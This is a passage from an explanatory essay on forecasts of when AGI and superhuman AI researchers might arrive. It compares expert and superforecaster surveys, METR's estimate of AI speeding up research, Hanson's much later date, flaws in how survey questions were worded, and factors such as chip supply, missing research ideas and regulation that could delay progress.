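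Forecasting what the panel will agree on is slightly different from forecasting AGI. Experts might argue for years about a system that already met the definition, or accept one that fell slightly short. A system that a company kept for its own use wouldn't count. Nobody knows who will be on the panel in 2050. But the institute needs some way to settle the question, and a vote is more practical than testing AI in every office job.

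The experts also disagree a lot, which the median doesn't show. In the panel's earlier surveys, Tetlock and Karger found that about half the variation in forecasts came from differences between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

The panel may also have been too cautious. The median expert gave an even chance that by 2030 a model would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a person eight hours, while the median superforecaster said 2028. If the trend in METR's results continued after April, models reached that mark in about October 2026, although METR has had trouble measuring the newest ones.

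About 68% of the experts expected AI to make Americans worse at forming meaningful relationships over the next 20 years. If they are right, AI could be better at relationships than people are in 2050 and still be worse than people are today.

### Forecasts for the next few years

Adam Khoja expects AGI much sooner. In an October 2025 article with Laura Hiscott, he gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% on the framework of Hendrycks and colleagues by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Khoja and Hiscott looked at where GPT-5 had lost points and estimated how much research it would take to close each gap. They thought that ordinary engineering could deal with vision, sound, speed and hallucination, and that only long-term memory needed a breakthrough, about as big as the first reasoning models of 2024. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI,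 had recently put AGI about a decade away.

Khoja's forecast bears directly on memory and speed because the ten abilities count equally. A model that scores above 95 must earn more than half the points for each, including long-term storage. It could still score zero on theory of mind, which is worth only 2 points.

A straight line through GPT-4's and GPT-5's scores would pass 95% in about September 2028, close to Khoja's even-odds date. But both models scored zero for long-term storage, the ability that most needs a breakthrough, so there is no trend to extend for it.

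The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, has even shorter timelines. In November, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development. Such an AI would be so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

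Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on a report by METR, whose researchers estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before and that AI accounted for most of the acceleration. From these estimates, Lifland's team calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even the team's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. If AI speeds up AI research, better AI arrives sooner and speeds up the research further.

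They also extended several trends to estimate when the superhuman researcher would arrive. Anthropic's figures on the share of its research done by AI pointed to late 2027, and workers' reports of how much AI helps them pointed to mid-2028. The AI Futures Project's full model, adjusted to match METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027. These methods rely on overlapping evidence, much of it from one company, so their rough agreement is less convincing than it looks.

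Outsiders can't check the central estimate. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important evidence because it could help competitors. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

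The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts several times in a year. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its earlier model had, largely because the group expected AI to speed up research less before then. (The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says news articles made substantial errors in reporting the change.) By April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. METR's report then undermined the main reason the group had given for its later forecast in December 2025.

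In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) reports that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027, because AI that speeds up research could create a runaway loop.

Some people who follow this evidence doubt the new dates. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, and worries that others are overreacting (*Quickly, There's No Time*). Naam objects that the forecasts are based on tidy tests. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. By contrast, Todd (2026) argues in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI company leaders' forecasts for the previous 18 months were only slightly too optimistic, while experts and superforecasters underestimated progress.

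METR's estimate would matter for 2050 even if the runaway loop never happened. If AI progress stayed at twice its old pace, the next 12 years would bring as much progress as 24 years at the old pace. Abilities forecast for 2050 at the old pace would arrive by the end of 2038.

### The case for a much later date

In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, the economist Robin Hanson gives a much later median date for human-level AI, about 2150, and is fairly sure it won't arrive within thirty years. He wrote this when GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were making news, so those thirty years end in the early 2050s.

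Hanson has two main reasons. He left university in 1983 to work on AI because its latest demonstrations made human-level AI seem close, but he has since learned that similar demonstrations have appeared every decade since 1950. He argues that people underestimate how far off it is because their own minds feel simpler than they are. His second reason is that human workers earn far more than machines do, and AI's share of earnings has been tiny and has risen very slowly.

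The history is a good reason for caution, but today's models do far more than give impressive demonstrations. The argument from income depends on how fast AI's share grows. If AI earned 0.1% of what human workers earn and that fraction doubled every year, AI would earn about as much as they do in ten years. Income also measures how much people use AI, which can lag well behind what AI can do.

No group of forecasters has a proven record of predicting as far ahead as 2050. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in 2023 Samotsvety, a successful forecasting team with a strong interest in AI, gave about a 28% chance of AGI by 2030. It warns that such teams earned their reputations by predicting current events a short time ahead, which may not prepare them to predict a radically new technology decades away.

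| Forecaster | Made in | What they forecast | Date or chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 50% by 2047 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | About 40% by 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | About 40% by 2047 |
| Adam Khoja | October 2025 | A score above 95% on the Hendrycks framework | 50% by the end of 2028, 80% by the end of 2030 |
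| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Robin Hanson | Early 2020s | Human-level AI | 50% by about 2150 |

### Why AGI dates are not dates for memory, speed or social reliability

AI could exceed human limits in memory, speed and social reliability without reaching AGI. An assistant that always replied at the right moment, remembered what mattered and never lost its temper could still be unable to audit a company or design a bridge, as AGI would need to do. AI already stores text and reads faster than any person, and most of the AGI dates in the table are still years away.

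AGI could also arrive first. Under LEAP's definition, a system can fail at up to 10% of the tasks in each occupation and still count as AGI. For a social worker, those could be the tasks that depend on knowing a family for years or calming an angry parent. In many office jobs, a system that reread its notes every morning would do well enough without lasting memory of its own. The definition also covers only paid work, so it leaves out most of what people do for their friends.

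AGI would probably still bring the other dates forward, because it could help solve the remaining problems. A superhuman AI researcher might find a good method of continual learning or a faster voice system within months. Social reliability would take longer to establish, because some of the evidence comes only from watching relationships over time. Even a superhuman researcher could not shorten a study that follows people and their assistants for five years. If suitable systems existed by 2030, four such studies could be run in a row before 2050.

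### How the wording changes the answer

In their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined answers gave an even chance by 2047. Other researchers were asked the same question about every occupation, and their answers gave an even chance by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but they were 69 years apart. The date for tasks was also 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey.

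How people are asked to answer also affects their forecasts. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples of other unlikely events, the median was 1 in 15 million.

LEAP's first survey, in 2025, also had a wording problem. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of the panel would later choose each description as the best match. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%. The institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, although the question asked for a share of the panel rather than a probability.

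However, a predicted share of votes is not a probability. An expert who is certain that AI will progress slowly, but expects 23% of the panel to misjudge it as rapid, should answer 23% despite seeing no chance of rapid progress. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal argues that many of the experts probably misread the question anyway, because it was long and complicated. If they gave their own probabilities instead, the original report may have been roughly right by accident. The institute changed its wording to match the question it had asked, but maintained that the main findings stood.

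Readers of the announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, also criticised the descriptions. Even the slow description has AI handling about half of all freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and experts could not choose a description with less progress. A member of the institute replied that experts only had to choose the best match, so anyone who expected less could choose slow. That is a fair defence, but an ambitious minimum could still encourage people to expect more.

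The 2026 question about AGI is about the probability that a majority will agree, which avoids the confusion over votes, but its definition of AGI could be clearer. A footnote to the institute's announcement describes AGI as a system that outperforms the top human on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a much harder standard than the 90th percentile.

### What could delay progress

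Larger models need more chips and electricity, and either could run short. Connecting a new data centre to the grid can take years. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced AI chips, so a war or blockade there could severely cut the supply. Governments also restrict who can buy these chips. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (November 2026) reported that Nvidia had stopped sending AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia after the United States tightened its rules to limit Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad.

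Shortages like these could easily make a forecast for 2028 wrong, but they would have to last a long time to do the same to a forecast for 2050. Suppose developers needed 1,000 times as much computing power as they have now. If their supply grew fourfold every year, they would reach that amount in about five years. If it only doubled every two years, they would reach it in about twenty, which is before 2050.

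A missing idea is harder to plan for, because nobody knows how long it will take to find. Continual learning may need a new idea, and so may training models on the long-term effects of their advice, because no computer can score those effects at the end of a conversation. Zvi describes a widespread view that AI research still needs people mainly for their taste, meaning their sense of which ideas are worth trying. If AI acquires that taste soon, missing ideas may cause little delay. Otherwise, the forecasts for 2027 and 2028 will probably turn out wrong, and progress will depend on human researchers for longer.

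Governments or companies could also choose to slow AI down. In November 2026, Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported that Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari wanted Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Some companies want limits too. Zvi's *AI #197* describes an essay in which Dario Amodei set out what AI laws should include, and an OpenAI proposal to track progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, but their forecasts assume that nothing like this happens. LEAP's AGI question has no such condition, which may explain part of the difference between the two sets of dates.

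Even a ten-year pause that began in 2027 would leave 13 years before 2050. A permanent ban on superintelligence would have a larger effect on AGI, but it might still allow an assistant that was better than people only at conversation. Narrower laws could matter more here, such as limits on how long an assistant may keep personal conversations or bans on chatbots that encourage emotional attachment. Under such laws, companies might be unable to sell an AI that remembers a user's life better than any friend could, even if they knew how to build one.
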